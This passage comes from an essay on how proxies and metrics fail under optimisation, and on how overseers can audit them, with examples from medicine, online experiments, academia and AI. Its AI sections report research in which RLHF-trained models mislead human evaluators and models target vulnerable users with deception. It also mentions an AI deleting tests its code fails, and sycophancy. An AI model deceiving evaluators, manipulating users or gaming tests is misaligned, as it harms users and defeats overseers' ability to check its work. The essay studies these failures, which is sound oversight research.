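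They call the share of harmful results the "resilience probability", which is confusing because a high value means danger. They also report a lower bound on the effect, such as the value that 90% of the results exceed, and list the assumptions about bending under which that bound stays above zero.

They applied the procedure to two HIV trials that compared three drugs with two. The earlier trial, with 830 patients, measured both the amount of virus in the blood and the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. For the later trial, with 352 patients, they had only the cell counts. With their chosen amount of bending, 1.4% of the simulated effects on the virus were harmful. Under the normal approximation they derive, the departures would have to be about 1.7 times as large for that share to reach 10%.

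Step 2 is the weak point because the new study contains no outcomes, so its data can't show how much bending is realistic. Hsiao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about the form of the curves are strong. The result is best read as meaning that harm is unlikely if the new treatment differs from the old one by no more than the assumed amount. That condition may be false for a drug with an unfamiliar mechanism, or for a proxy that people have just found a new way to raise.

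In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take a worst-case approach to a different uncertainty. Even a complete trial can't show whether the people whose surrogate improved are the same ones whose outcome improved, because no patient both receives and doesn't receive a treatment. They consider all the patterns that fit the data and that the analyst finds plausible, then look for the use of the surrogate that does best under the least favourable pattern.

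In its simplest form, the method predicts each person's effect on the outcome by multiplying their effect on the surrogate by a weight β. Compared with ignoring the surrogate, this reduces the mean squared error by

2βc − β²G,

where c is the average product of the two effects and G is the average squared effect on the surrogate. Suppose G is 1 and the data allow c to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The safest weight is 0.2, which guarantees an improvement of 0.04. If c could instead be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.6, every weight other than zero could make the prediction worse, so the method gives the surrogate no weight at all.

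This is a sensible default for an overseer who fears harm more than delay, though it will also reject some useful surrogates. It doesn't calculate how large a departure would reverse a conclusion. It also assumes that outcomes and surrogates depend on people's measured characteristics in the same way in the new and old populations, which is close to the assumption that Hsiao and colleagues set out to relax.

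A treatment can also improve both the surrogate and the outcome on average while leaving many people worse off. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) construct a case in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate harms nobody, but the treatment still harms 23.5% of people. It helps 26.5%, so the average outcome improves by 3 points. They say this could happen with warfarin, which prevents strokes but causes dangerous bleeding in some patients. If true utility depends on who gains and who loses, even a perfect forecast of the average outcome won't fully capture it.

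### Combining early measures in a surrogate index

A single surrogate is likely to miss some of the ways a treatment affects the outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019) proposes combining several early measures into a *surrogate index*. Analysts build a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measures, using older records that contain both. They then apply the formula to everyone in a new experiment. The difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-term effect.

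Suppose the heart drug's toxicity shows up early as an abnormal blood test. Among untreated patients, 5% have an abnormal test, whether or not their rhythm disorder is suppressed, and an abnormal test adds 10 percentage points to their risk of death. Of the untreated patients with a normal test, 1.5% die if their disorder is suppressed and 5.5% die if it isn't, so the overall death rates are still 2% and 6%. The drug raises the share of patients with an abnormal test to 45%.

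| Early measures used | Predicted deaths without the drug | Predicted deaths with the drug | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression only | 4.8% | 2.8% | −2 points |
| Suppression and blood test | 4.8% | 6.8% | +2 points |

The index gets the right answer because it includes a sign of the toxic effect, and because 5% of the patients in the old records had that sign. If none had, the records could not have shown how dangerous it was.

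The method relies on three assumptions:

- *Fair comparison.* The treated and untreated groups in the new experiment are alike before treatment, as random assignment ensures on average.
- *Surrogacy.* Among people with the same early measures, the late outcome doesn't depend on whether they received the treatment.
- *Comparability.* The early measures predict the late outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the old records.

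Surrogacy is the hardest condition to meet. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) shows that it holds if the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures, and no unmeasured factor influences both the outcome and either the treatment or the early measures. Random assignment rules out only the unmeasured factors that influence the treatment. More early measures help if they capture further effects of the treatment or hidden differences between people, but nobody can be sure the list is complete.

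Athey and colleagues tested the index on a California job-training experiment with nine years of employment records, which let them compare its predictions with the actual results. The index used only employment in the first year and a half, but it closely predicted the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. The index can be more precise because it ignores later changes in employment unrelated to the training. If surrogacy fails, however, the smaller standard error makes a wrong estimate look more certain.

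This test was favourable because the early and late measures were of the same kind and nobody had designed the training to raise the index. Once people optimise an index, they may, as with any proxy, raise the early measures in ways that don't appear in the old records. Comparability then fails, even if the formula was exactly right when the analysts built it.

### Short-run gains that reverse

Internet companies run thousands of randomised experiments, but most last only a few weeks. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. People had to search again and clicked on more advertisements, which raised two of the company's main measures of success, queries per user by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

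Queries per user equals visits per user times queries per visit. Suppose a user makes 10 visits a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20 queries. If worse results raise queries per visit to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If the user later cuts back to 8.5 visits, the total falls to 18.7, below where it started. Kohavi and colleagues therefore preferred visits per user as a measure of success. Visits are closer to what the company wants in the long run, but habits change slowly, so a short experiment may not detect the loss.

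In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang directly measured this kind of slow change at Google. They studied how people learn to ignore advertisements when the ones they see are poor. They showed different advertisements to randomly chosen groups of users for a period, then showed every group the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what the users had learned.

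Here is how such learning can reverse a result. Suppose a website shows 10% more advertisements, and users gradually become 12% less likely to click on each one, with half of the remaining change happening every 60 days. If revenue is proportional to clicks, it changes as follows:

| Time since the increase | Change in revenue |
|---|---|
| At once | +10.0% |
| 1 week | +9.0% |
| 4 weeks | +6.4% |
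| 4 months | about 0 |
| Eventually | −3.2% |

A four-week experiment would show a clear gain. The downward trend within those four weeks is a warning, but the gain might still level off at 5%, and four weeks of noisy data would rarely show whether it will. Google used its findings to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures, and halved the number of ads in its mobile search results. Hohnhold and colleagues concluded that showing fewer ads could be neutral or even good for business in the long run.

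The department can't run thousands of experiments, but it can write down its forecasts. When it adopts the publication count, it could use early citations and outside scholars' ratings to predict how many of that year's papers other researchers will still be using five years later. It should keep counting how many are actually still in use, even after it has come to trust the forecast. After five years, it will learn whether early citations still predict lasting use under the new promotion rule. If they don't, its forecasts for papers published in the following four years are suspect too.

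## Have people judge a sample, and know what they miss

The department won't know for five years whether its papers last, but it can ask someone to read a few of them now. An *audit* is a careful, labour-intensive judgement of a sample of cases by the standard that matters. It comes closest to measuring true utility because a careful reader can notice that papers have become unoriginal even if nobody listed originality as a risk. It still misses whatever the cases don't contain. For example, someone who reads only the papers won't learn how the department treats its doctoral students.

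The overseer draws cases at random, has auditors judge each one good or bad, and tracks the rate of bad ones. The draw should be random because the cases people notice anyway, such as prize-winning papers or answers that users complained about, are unusual. The auditors shouldn't know a case's proxy score, which could sway them, or whether the case dates from before or after the optimisation began.

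### How many cases to audit

Suppose that 5% of an AI system's answers are bad and the overseer wants to notice a rise to 8%. The number of bad answers in a sample varies by chance, so the overseer has to choose how often to accept a false alarm (say 5% of the time) and how often to catch a real rise (say 80% of the time). The number of audits needed is then roughly

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

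where p₀ is the share of answers that the auditors flag as bad before the rise and p₁ is the share they flag after it. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| Auditor | Flagged when 5% are bad | Flagged when 8% are bad | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5% | 8% | about 380 |
| Catches 70% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones | 8.25% | 10.2% | about 1,300 |

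The imperfect auditor needs more than three times as many audits, even though it seems quite good. More than half of the answers it flags are good ones, because good answers are so common. The rise of 3 percentage points also appears as a rise of less than 2 in its results.

Both figures assume the overseer already knows the starting rate. If the overseer doesn't, even a perfect auditor has to judge about 830 answers from before the optimisation and 830 from after.

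Small audits can reveal a collapse in quality, but they usually miss a slow decline. Suppose the department, which can't afford hundreds of audits, pays outside scholars to read 20 papers chosen at random. If a tenth of its papers are still poor, as in the past, the scholars will find five or more poor ones only about 4% of the time, so five is a reasonable threshold for concern. With that threshold, the department would detect a rise to 30% about three times in four, but a rise to 15% only about one time in six.

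Rare harms are even harder to find in a sample. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude. The most common severe problem, a risk that the user would form false beliefs, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 380 would contain no such conversation 68% of the time. The overseer would need to sample about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one.

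An overseer can find harm with fewer audits by sampling more heavily where harm is likely. Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates in personal areas such as relationships. Suppose 0.1% of all conversations were harmful, and half of those fell within a twentieth of the total. The rate in that twentieth would be 1%, and 300 audits there would give the same 95% chance of finding at least one harmful conversation. The overseer then has to give those audits less weight when estimating the overall rate.

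### Testing as the verdicts come in

If true utility is falling quickly, the overseer shouldn't have to wait for all 380 verdicts. But frequent checks make false alarms more likely. An overseer who tests a fresh batch every month, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed.

A *sequential test* lets the overseer look after every verdict without this problem. In the example with perfect auditors, the overseer keeps a running score that starts at 0:

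- A bad answer adds 0.470, which is the logarithm of 0.08/0.05.
- A good answer subtracts 0.032, because the logarithm of 0.92/0.95 is −0.032.

Each step reflects how much more or less likely that verdict is at a rate of 8% than at 5%. The overseer raises the alarm if the score reaches 2.77 and concludes that the rate hasn't risen if it falls to −1.56. Six bad answers in a row at the start would raise the alarm. These limits give roughly the same error rates as the fixed sample, but the test needs only about 190 audits on average if the rate is still 5%, and about 240 if it is 8%.

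This version stops once it reaches a decision, but the rate might still rise next month. For continuous monitoring, the overseer can reset the score to 0 whenever it would become negative, so that a long good period doesn't hide a later decline. If the alarm is set to go off at a score of 3, false alarms happen roughly once every 2,900 audits, and detecting a rise to 8% takes roughly 280 audits.

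### Stretching a few audits with predictions

Auditors can judge only a few hundred answers, but a computer model can predict their verdict on every answer. The predictions will contain mistakes, so statisticians use the audits to correct for them, a method called *prediction-powered inference*.

Suppose a model flags 8.24% of 100,000 answers as bad. Auditors judge a random 500 of them and find that the model missed 8 bad answers and wrongly flagged 9 good ones. On net, it flagged one answer too many, or 0.2% of the sample. Subtracting 0.2 percentage points from 8.24% gives an estimate that 8.04% of all the answers are bad.

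The standard error of this estimate is about 0.83 percentage points. Without the predictions, the 500 audits would give a standard error of 1.21 points, and it would take about 1,070 audits to bring that down to 0.83.

The correction works even if the model is biased, because the audited answers are a random sample of the ones it judged. But a poor model adds noise. In this example, if its judgments differed from the auditors' on more than roughly 7% of answers, the simple correction would be less precise than the audits alone.

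The method also can't correct for mistakes the auditors make, because it estimates what they would have said about all 100,000 answers.

### Errors that more audits don't cure

Auditors make some mistakes at random, for example because they are tired or misread a sentence. More audits make up for these, as the rise from 380 to 1,300 shows. Optimisation creates a different kind of error, because training that rewards answers people approve of also rewards bad answers whose faults people don't notice. The bad answers that remain are therefore the ones auditors are most likely to pass.

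The table below shows what happens if the share of bad answers rises from 5% to 8% while the auditors get worse at recognising them. The auditors wrongly flag 5% of good answers throughout. The last column is the overseer's estimate of the share of bad answers if the overseer corrects for the auditors' mistakes but assumes they still catch 70% of bad answers.

| Share of bad answers caught | Share of all answers flagged | Estimated share of bad answers |
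|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| 52% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| 46% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 7.8% | 4.3% |

Before the rise in bad answers, the auditors flagged 8.25% of answers. If they now catch 52% of bad answers, the overseer would need about 18,000 audits to notice the rise. If they catch 46%, the rise is practically invisible. If they catch 40%, the flagged rate falls to 7.8%, so the answers seem to have improved, and more audits only make the overseer more confident of this. With 100,000 audits, the margin of error would be about 0.2 points, so the fall would look like proof of an improvement.

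### People who judged a model trained to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a language model's output before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means training against a reward model. The model did two tasks with known correct answers. In one, it chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

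For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general human preferences and the other on judgements of this particular task. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators relied on simple tests too.

They then paid 35 freelancers to judge the answers to the questions, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. These were their error rates:

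| Task | All verdicts that were wrong: before → after | Wrong answers that people accepted: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. On programming, the share of faulty programs that people caught fell from about 70% to 52%, as in the second row of the earlier example. On the questions, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell by about 24 points, the same drop that hides the rise in bad answers in the third row.

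The evaluators hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. According to their feedback, the trained model invented more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were also harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how far this result applies to normal training. They found that the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the passage. Neither model had enough information to identify the correct answers, so training could teach little besides sounding convincing. When they reran the experiment with the original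 set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did this for only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, since human judges often can't check everything either.

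Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. The human results still show that people can become much worse at catching mistakes while trying just as hard, at least when a model has learned to persuade without being able to learn the truth. That is a real danger wherever the people or reward models that supply feedback can't check the answers.

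### Measuring what the auditors miss

An overseer therefore has to keep measuring what share of bad cases the auditors catch, using recent cases. Ordinary random samples are poor for this because they contain so few bad cases. In Jarmak's example, a random sample of 100 contains only two, so missing one halves the measured catch rate. A sample of 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 bad cases gives a much steadier estimate, though the overseer has to reweight the results to reflect how common each kind is.

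High agreement between two auditors can also be misleading, because some of it may be due to chance. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders both pass 85 cases out of 100, both flag 5 and disagree on the remaining 10. They agree on 90% of cases, but since each grader passes 90% of cases, they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

The most useful check is to give experts much more time to review some of the cases that ordinary auditors passed. In the example where the catch rate fell from 70% to 52%, the share of bad answers among those passed rose from 1.6% to 4.2%. If the experts are nearly always right, a few hundred of these second audits are enough to detect the change, while it would take about 18,000 ordinary audits. In the department, a scholar would spend a week on a paper that a colleague approved after an hour.

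### What developers believed about their own speed

If people who work with a system every day could tell whether it was helping, asking them would save the time and money of an audit. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools.

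The developers forecast the effect of the tools before the tasks and estimated it again at the end of the study. For a task that takes an hour without AI, their answers and the result would be:

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast (24% less time) | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards (20% less) | 48 minutes |
| Measured result (19% more) | 71 minutes |

Experts were even further off. Those in economics forecast 39% less time, and those in machine learning forecast 38% less. The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown is wide, from about 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts the developers' belief that they had worked faster.

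This result shows that competent people can misjudge even the direction of an effect on their own work. A developer does each task either with AI or without it and never sees how long it would have taken the other way, so they have nothing to compare their impression with. The result doesn't show that AI slows developers down in general, because the study covered a few experts working on projects they knew very well, with tools from early 2025.

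In a February update, METR (2026) reports on a follow-up experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the newly recruited ones took 4% less. The intervals around both estimates extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR thinks it probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI, so the true gain is probably larger.

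An overseer should therefore measure the effect of a new tool before people come to depend on it. After that, comparing people with and without the tool requires volunteers who are willing to give it up, and they may be the people it helps least.

Surveys avoid that problem but bring back the earlier one. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was that they worked 3 times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things it makes easy. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, though the project had little need for one.

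Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Their work may also differ from that of other groups, or they may have overcorrected.

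### What users like and what serves them

Companies that build AI assistants collect a simpler kind of judgement when users click thumbs up or thumbs down. To find cases where these ratings might conflict with users' interests, Sharma and colleagues used an AI system to flag conversations that could lead people to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that wasn't their own, or act against their values. The conversations that risked false beliefs most often did so through flattering agreement rather than invented facts.

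They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Whichever of the three risks was present, users gave a thumbs up more often than average. The ratings changed when there were signs that the harm had already happened:

| What the conversation showed | Thumbs-up rate compared with average |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms | Higher |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
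| The user had adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own | Much lower |
| The user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

Users who showed signs of the last two harms often expressed regret. Some had sent a message the AI wrote for them and then felt it wasn't really theirs. People who had adopted a false belief usually still held it, so they had no reason to complain. Ratings can reflect harm that users have noticed, but unnoticed harm may count as success.

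This doesn't prove that users liked the answers *because* they were risky. People may be grateful for any help with a personal crisis, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The people who rate answers may also differ from other users.

A separate test by Sharma and colleagues was somewhat more reassuring. They took 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection didn't change the share of harmful answers very much. So a bias in users' ratings doesn't necessarily carry over to the reward model, though selecting with this one didn't make harmful answers much rarer either.

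### Impressions against metrics

Neth's stopping rule depends on an overall sense of whether things are getting better or worse. He has doubts about it, and the developers' mistake is a good reason to share them. People who prefer metrics can add that others can check a number, while an impression may reflect someone's mood, prejudice or interests. The department head, for example, may sincerely believe that research is improving under a rule they introduced.

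Impressions are useful because, as Campbell saw, they can reveal a loss that the metric leaves out, such as when a journal editor notices that papers are nearly identical.

In 2025, METR trusted its measurements over developers' belief that AI had made them faster. In 2026, it relied largely on conversations with developers to conclude that they probably were faster than before, because its new measurements had become unreliable. Both decisions are reasonable, since the first trial compared randomly assigned tasks and the second had lost many of the tasks that mattered most.

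Whether to trust impressions or metrics depends on what is being judged. People are bad at estimating a small change in an average, especially without a comparison, but they are better at noticing a new kind of failure when they see an example. If developers say that AI saves them 20% of their time, a trial should settle whether it does. If they say that the AI has started to delete tests that its code fails, someone should check, even if every metric is improving.

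An overseer can also learn whose impressions to take seriously by recording them and comparing them with later audits. Suppose the staff complain that research is getting worse in 80% of the years when it is, but also in 60% of the years when it isn't. If the probability of a decline was 50% before they complained, their complaint raises it to only 57%. If they complained in only 10% of the years without a decline, their complaint would raise it to 89%.

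The department could ask its staff every year, before anyone sees the publication count, whether its research is getting better or worse and which papers made them think so. Outside scholars should read those papers as well as the random 20. But the department should calculate the share of poor papers from the random 20 alone, because the papers the staff named aren't a random sample.

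## Check whether the optimisation has changed the judge

When the department asks its staff each year whether their research is improving, it assumes that they still mean the same thing by good research. After a few years under a promotion rule that counts papers, they may instead think a good paper is one that journals accept quickly, and so sincerely report that the work is getting better. Auditors who overlook a fault will usually admit it once someone points it out, but people whose standard has changed can see the fault and not mind it, so giving them more time or more papers to read doesn't help.

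The two-feature example shows how this defeats the stopping rule. True utility was happiness plus beauty, and the optimiser raised happiness alone. Suppose the overseer at first gives the two features equal weight, but attends to happiness so much that the weights drift:

| State (happiness, beauty) | Overseer's current weights | Value by the original weights | Value by the current weights |
|---|---|---|---|
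| (3, 3) | 1 and 1 | 6 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 1.3 and 0.7 | 6.58 | 6.76 |
| (4, 2) | 1.6 and 0.4 | 6 | 7.2 |
| (4.25, 0) | 1.9 and 0.1 | 4.25 | 8.07 |

This overseer measures both features perfectly and reports honestly, but sees an improvement at every step and never stops.

### How a measure replaces a value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes how this happens:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
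2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit version of those values, which is typically simplified, standardised or expressed as a number.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

One of Nguyen's examples is a couple on holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbit counts. He guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, and that the step count was clearer than anything they could weigh against it.

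Value capture doesn't require a reward. The United Nations ranks countries by quality of life, and the ranking came with a long report warning that it was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to move up the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it.

Rewards can change what people do without changing what they value. Nguyen discusses a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. After a magazine began to rank the schools, most gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor local communities, because a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants. The administrators may have valued those missions as much as before, but most prospective students seemed to care about the rank itself. If an overseer asked in private whether legal education had got worse, the administrators might give a useful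 answer, but those students probably wouldn't.

Asking people what they value may not reveal the change. In what Nguyen calls *application capture*, people describe their values as they always did but apply them using new criteria. An academic may say throughout their career that they care about truth and understanding, but gradually start to judge each article by its citations. Nguyen also notes that captured people can be wholehearted and energetic, with no inner conflict, so enthusiasm for the new regime is poor evidence that it is working.

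Nguyen doesn't count every use of a proxy as value capture. Someone can aim at a step count for a few months, then ask whether they feel happier and less clumsy, and drop the target if they don't. This is close to Neth's stopping rule, and it works only while the person remembers to ask. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten the larger goal.

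Nguyen and Neth explain the harm differently. Nguyen attributes it to poor fit. Large institutions need measures that work the same way everywhere, but people do best with values they have adjusted to their own lives, and they give up that adjustment when they adopt a ready-made value unchanged. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He was much happier once he started looking for elegant climbs instead.

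Neth explains the harm as proxy failure, in which people who adopt a proxy as their goal will optimise it until true utility falls. On this account, the harm depends on how hard they optimise, so a lightly optimised proxy may be fine. But his model keeps true utility fixed, as in the "original weights" column of the table. It gives no reason to prefer that column once people's values have changed.

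### Managers who mistake the measure for the goal

Accounting researchers have run experiments on a similar mistake, which they call *surrogation*. It means acting as though a measure were the goal it stands for. For example, a manager who should be improving customer satisfaction may start to treat the satisfaction survey score as if it were customer satisfaction.

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. People surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several. The tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when maximising the measure meant giving up something else of value, so the desire for money alone can't explain it.

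Without such a check, an experiment can't tell a changed judge from a well-paid one. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online participants to play the manager of a city water plant that wanted to cut costs. They chose among nine treatment options, all within the acceptable range for water quality, though a consultant had warned of possible harm to quality. Half the participants received a fixed payment and half received 20% of the money they saved the plant. Akinyele treated a higher-numbered choice as a sign of more surrogation:

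| Participants | Average option chosen (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 4.56 |
| Share of the savings | 6.98 |
| Told that the city council was flexible | 5.58 |
| Told that the city council was controlling | 6.03 |

Pay has a large effect, about one standard deviation, while the difference between the two descriptions of the council could easily be chance. But the participants who chose bigger savings also earned more. They may have known they were trading away water quality, in which case pay changed their behaviour without changing their judgement. If so, an overseer could still learn the truth by asking them when nothing is at stake.

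Removing pay tied to a measure may not be enough to prevent surrogation. The study *Surrogation* found that managers surrogate when a measure is present, even with no pay attached, and it supports the idea that surrogating takes less effort than keeping the real goal in mind. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* suggests one reason. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were also more active when people read about measures than when they read about strategies.

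Researchers have found several ways to reduce surrogation. In the first experiments, paying people on more than one measure helped. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* reports that letting managers choose the strategy also reduced surrogation, but merely taking part in the discussion did not have the same effect. In a later experiment by the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley, people surrogated less when they could explain their decisions in their own words.

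The department could use all three measures by letting the staff decide what kind of research they want to be known for, rewarding more than the publication count, and asking candidates for promotion to explain in a page why their best paper matters. These should slow the drift, but they don't show whether it has already happened.

### When the same rating no longer means the same thing

Medical researchers face a related problem when they ask patients to rate their own quality of life. Illness and treatment can change a patient's internal standards, their priorities, or what they take quality of life to mean. Researchers call this *response shift*, and it makes ratings from before and after treatment hard to compare.

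Suppose a patient rates their energy at 60 out of 100 before treatment and at 60 again a year later. In between, they had weeks when they could hardly get out of bed, so they now give 60 to a state they would once have rated 45. Their energy has fallen by 15 points on their original scale, but their rating hasn't changed.

The *then-test* tries to correct for this. At the end of the year, researchers also ask the patient to rate how they were *before* treatment. The patient should apply the same standard to both periods. If they rate their earlier energy at 75, the estimated change is 60 − 75 = −15, and the difference between 75 and the original 60 shows how far their standard has moved.

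The main objection is that this relies on memory. The patient may simply remember the time before treatment as 15 points better than it was. Then neither their energy nor their standard has changed, but the three ratings are exactly the same. In general:

- current rating − retrospective rating = real change − memory error
- retrospective rating − original rating = change in standard + memory error

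The two equations contain three unknowns, so researchers can't work out each one from the ratings alone. They also can't assume that the memory errors average out to zero, because patients who believe that a treatment works may conclude that they must have been worse before it, which would exaggerate the benefit.

The department is luckier, because nobody has to remember a paper. It can mix old papers with new ones, remove the dates and ask the staff to rate them all. Here is what it might find in three cases, if the older papers originally scored 7 out of 10:

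| How the staff's standard has changed | Older papers, rated now | Recent papers, rated now |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 7 | 5 |
| They have become 2 points more lenient | 9 | 7 |
| They now care less about originality and more about output | 5 | 7 |

In the last two cases, the yearly ratings stay at 7, so nothing seems to have happened. Rereading the older papers solves the problem in the second case, because the extra leniency applies to both sets and cancels out. In the third case, rereading makes things look better than the yearly ratings did, because the staff really do prefer the recent papers. Asking them more questions about the papers won't bring back their old view.

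The then-test has the same limit. At best it corrects for a change in how people use the scale. If a patient now cares less about energy and more about time with their family, asking them to judge the past by their new priorities won't show whether they are worse off by their old ones.

### AI systems that change the people who rate them

An AI system that learns from people's reactions can also change those reactions. Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, argues that many recommendation systems do this because platforms earn money when users engage or buy. On this account, the systems steer users towards the most profitable preferences instead of serving the preferences users already have. The argument is based on incentives, not experimental evidence.

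Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed rule for rewarding a system's actions in each situation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the rule depend on a person's current preferences, which the system's actions can change. A system that maximises its total reward can then succeed either by giving people what they want or by making them want something easier to provide.

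Suppose a user gives a week of documentaries a rating of 6 and a week of short clips a rating of 3. After one week of clips, their taste changes, and from then on they rate clips at 8 and documentaries at 2. Over ten weeks, the totals are:

| Values used to judge | Documentaries throughout | Clips throughout |
|---|---|---|
| The user's values at the time | 60 | 75 |
| The values the user started with | 60 | 30 |
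| The values the user ends with | 60 | 80 |

A system that maximises the ratings as they come in will choose the clips. It doesn't need to intend to manipulate the user, because changing the user's taste is part of the highest-scoring plan.

Shortening the system's planning period can help. In this example, a system that looks one or two weeks ahead prefers documentaries, and it prefers clips only when it looks ahead three weeks (19 against 18) or more. But Carroll and colleagues found this only a partial remedy, and a short-sighted system can still change people's tastes by accident. They also compared eight ways to define success when preferences can change. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious to be of much use.

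Neth cites experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues as evidence that language models become sycophantic and deceptive because users like it. In the experiments, models trained on positive feedback from simulated users, in situations such as giving advice, reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the users to get it. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. An auditor who read 50 random conversations from such a system would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Extra safety training and filtering by an AI judge helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

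These experiments used simulated users, so they show what training can find, but not how often real people would be fooled or whether their values would change for long. Sharma and colleagues found that real users who had adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings. We would expect this if optimisation had changed the judges, but it doesn't prove that this is the cause.

### Whose values count

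The staff now rate recent papers at 7 and older ones at 5. The promotion rule may have corrupted their judgement, or they may have learned that frequent short papers help other researchers more than rare polished ones. If they endorse the result by their present values, it is still unclear whether true utility has fallen. True utility covers everything that matters to the people concerned, and what matters to them has changed.

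Judging the results by people's earlier values protects them against manipulation, but it counts all learning as a loss. Until his twenties, Nguyen thought exercise was mainly about burning calories on a treadmill. By that standard, his later love of climbing would be worth only the calories it burned. Some people also have no settled earlier values to go back to. A doctoral student who arrives after the rule is introduced may form their whole idea of good research under it.

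Judging by people's later values respects those who have to live with the result. It seems presumptuous to tell them they are worse off because of what they used to want. But under this standard, any process passes if it changes people enough, and a system that optimises for their approval can increase that approval by changing them. Their consent doesn't solve this problem. Nguyen points out that people often buy a Fitbit because they *want* it to take over their motivation, and the values they end up with may still suit them badly.

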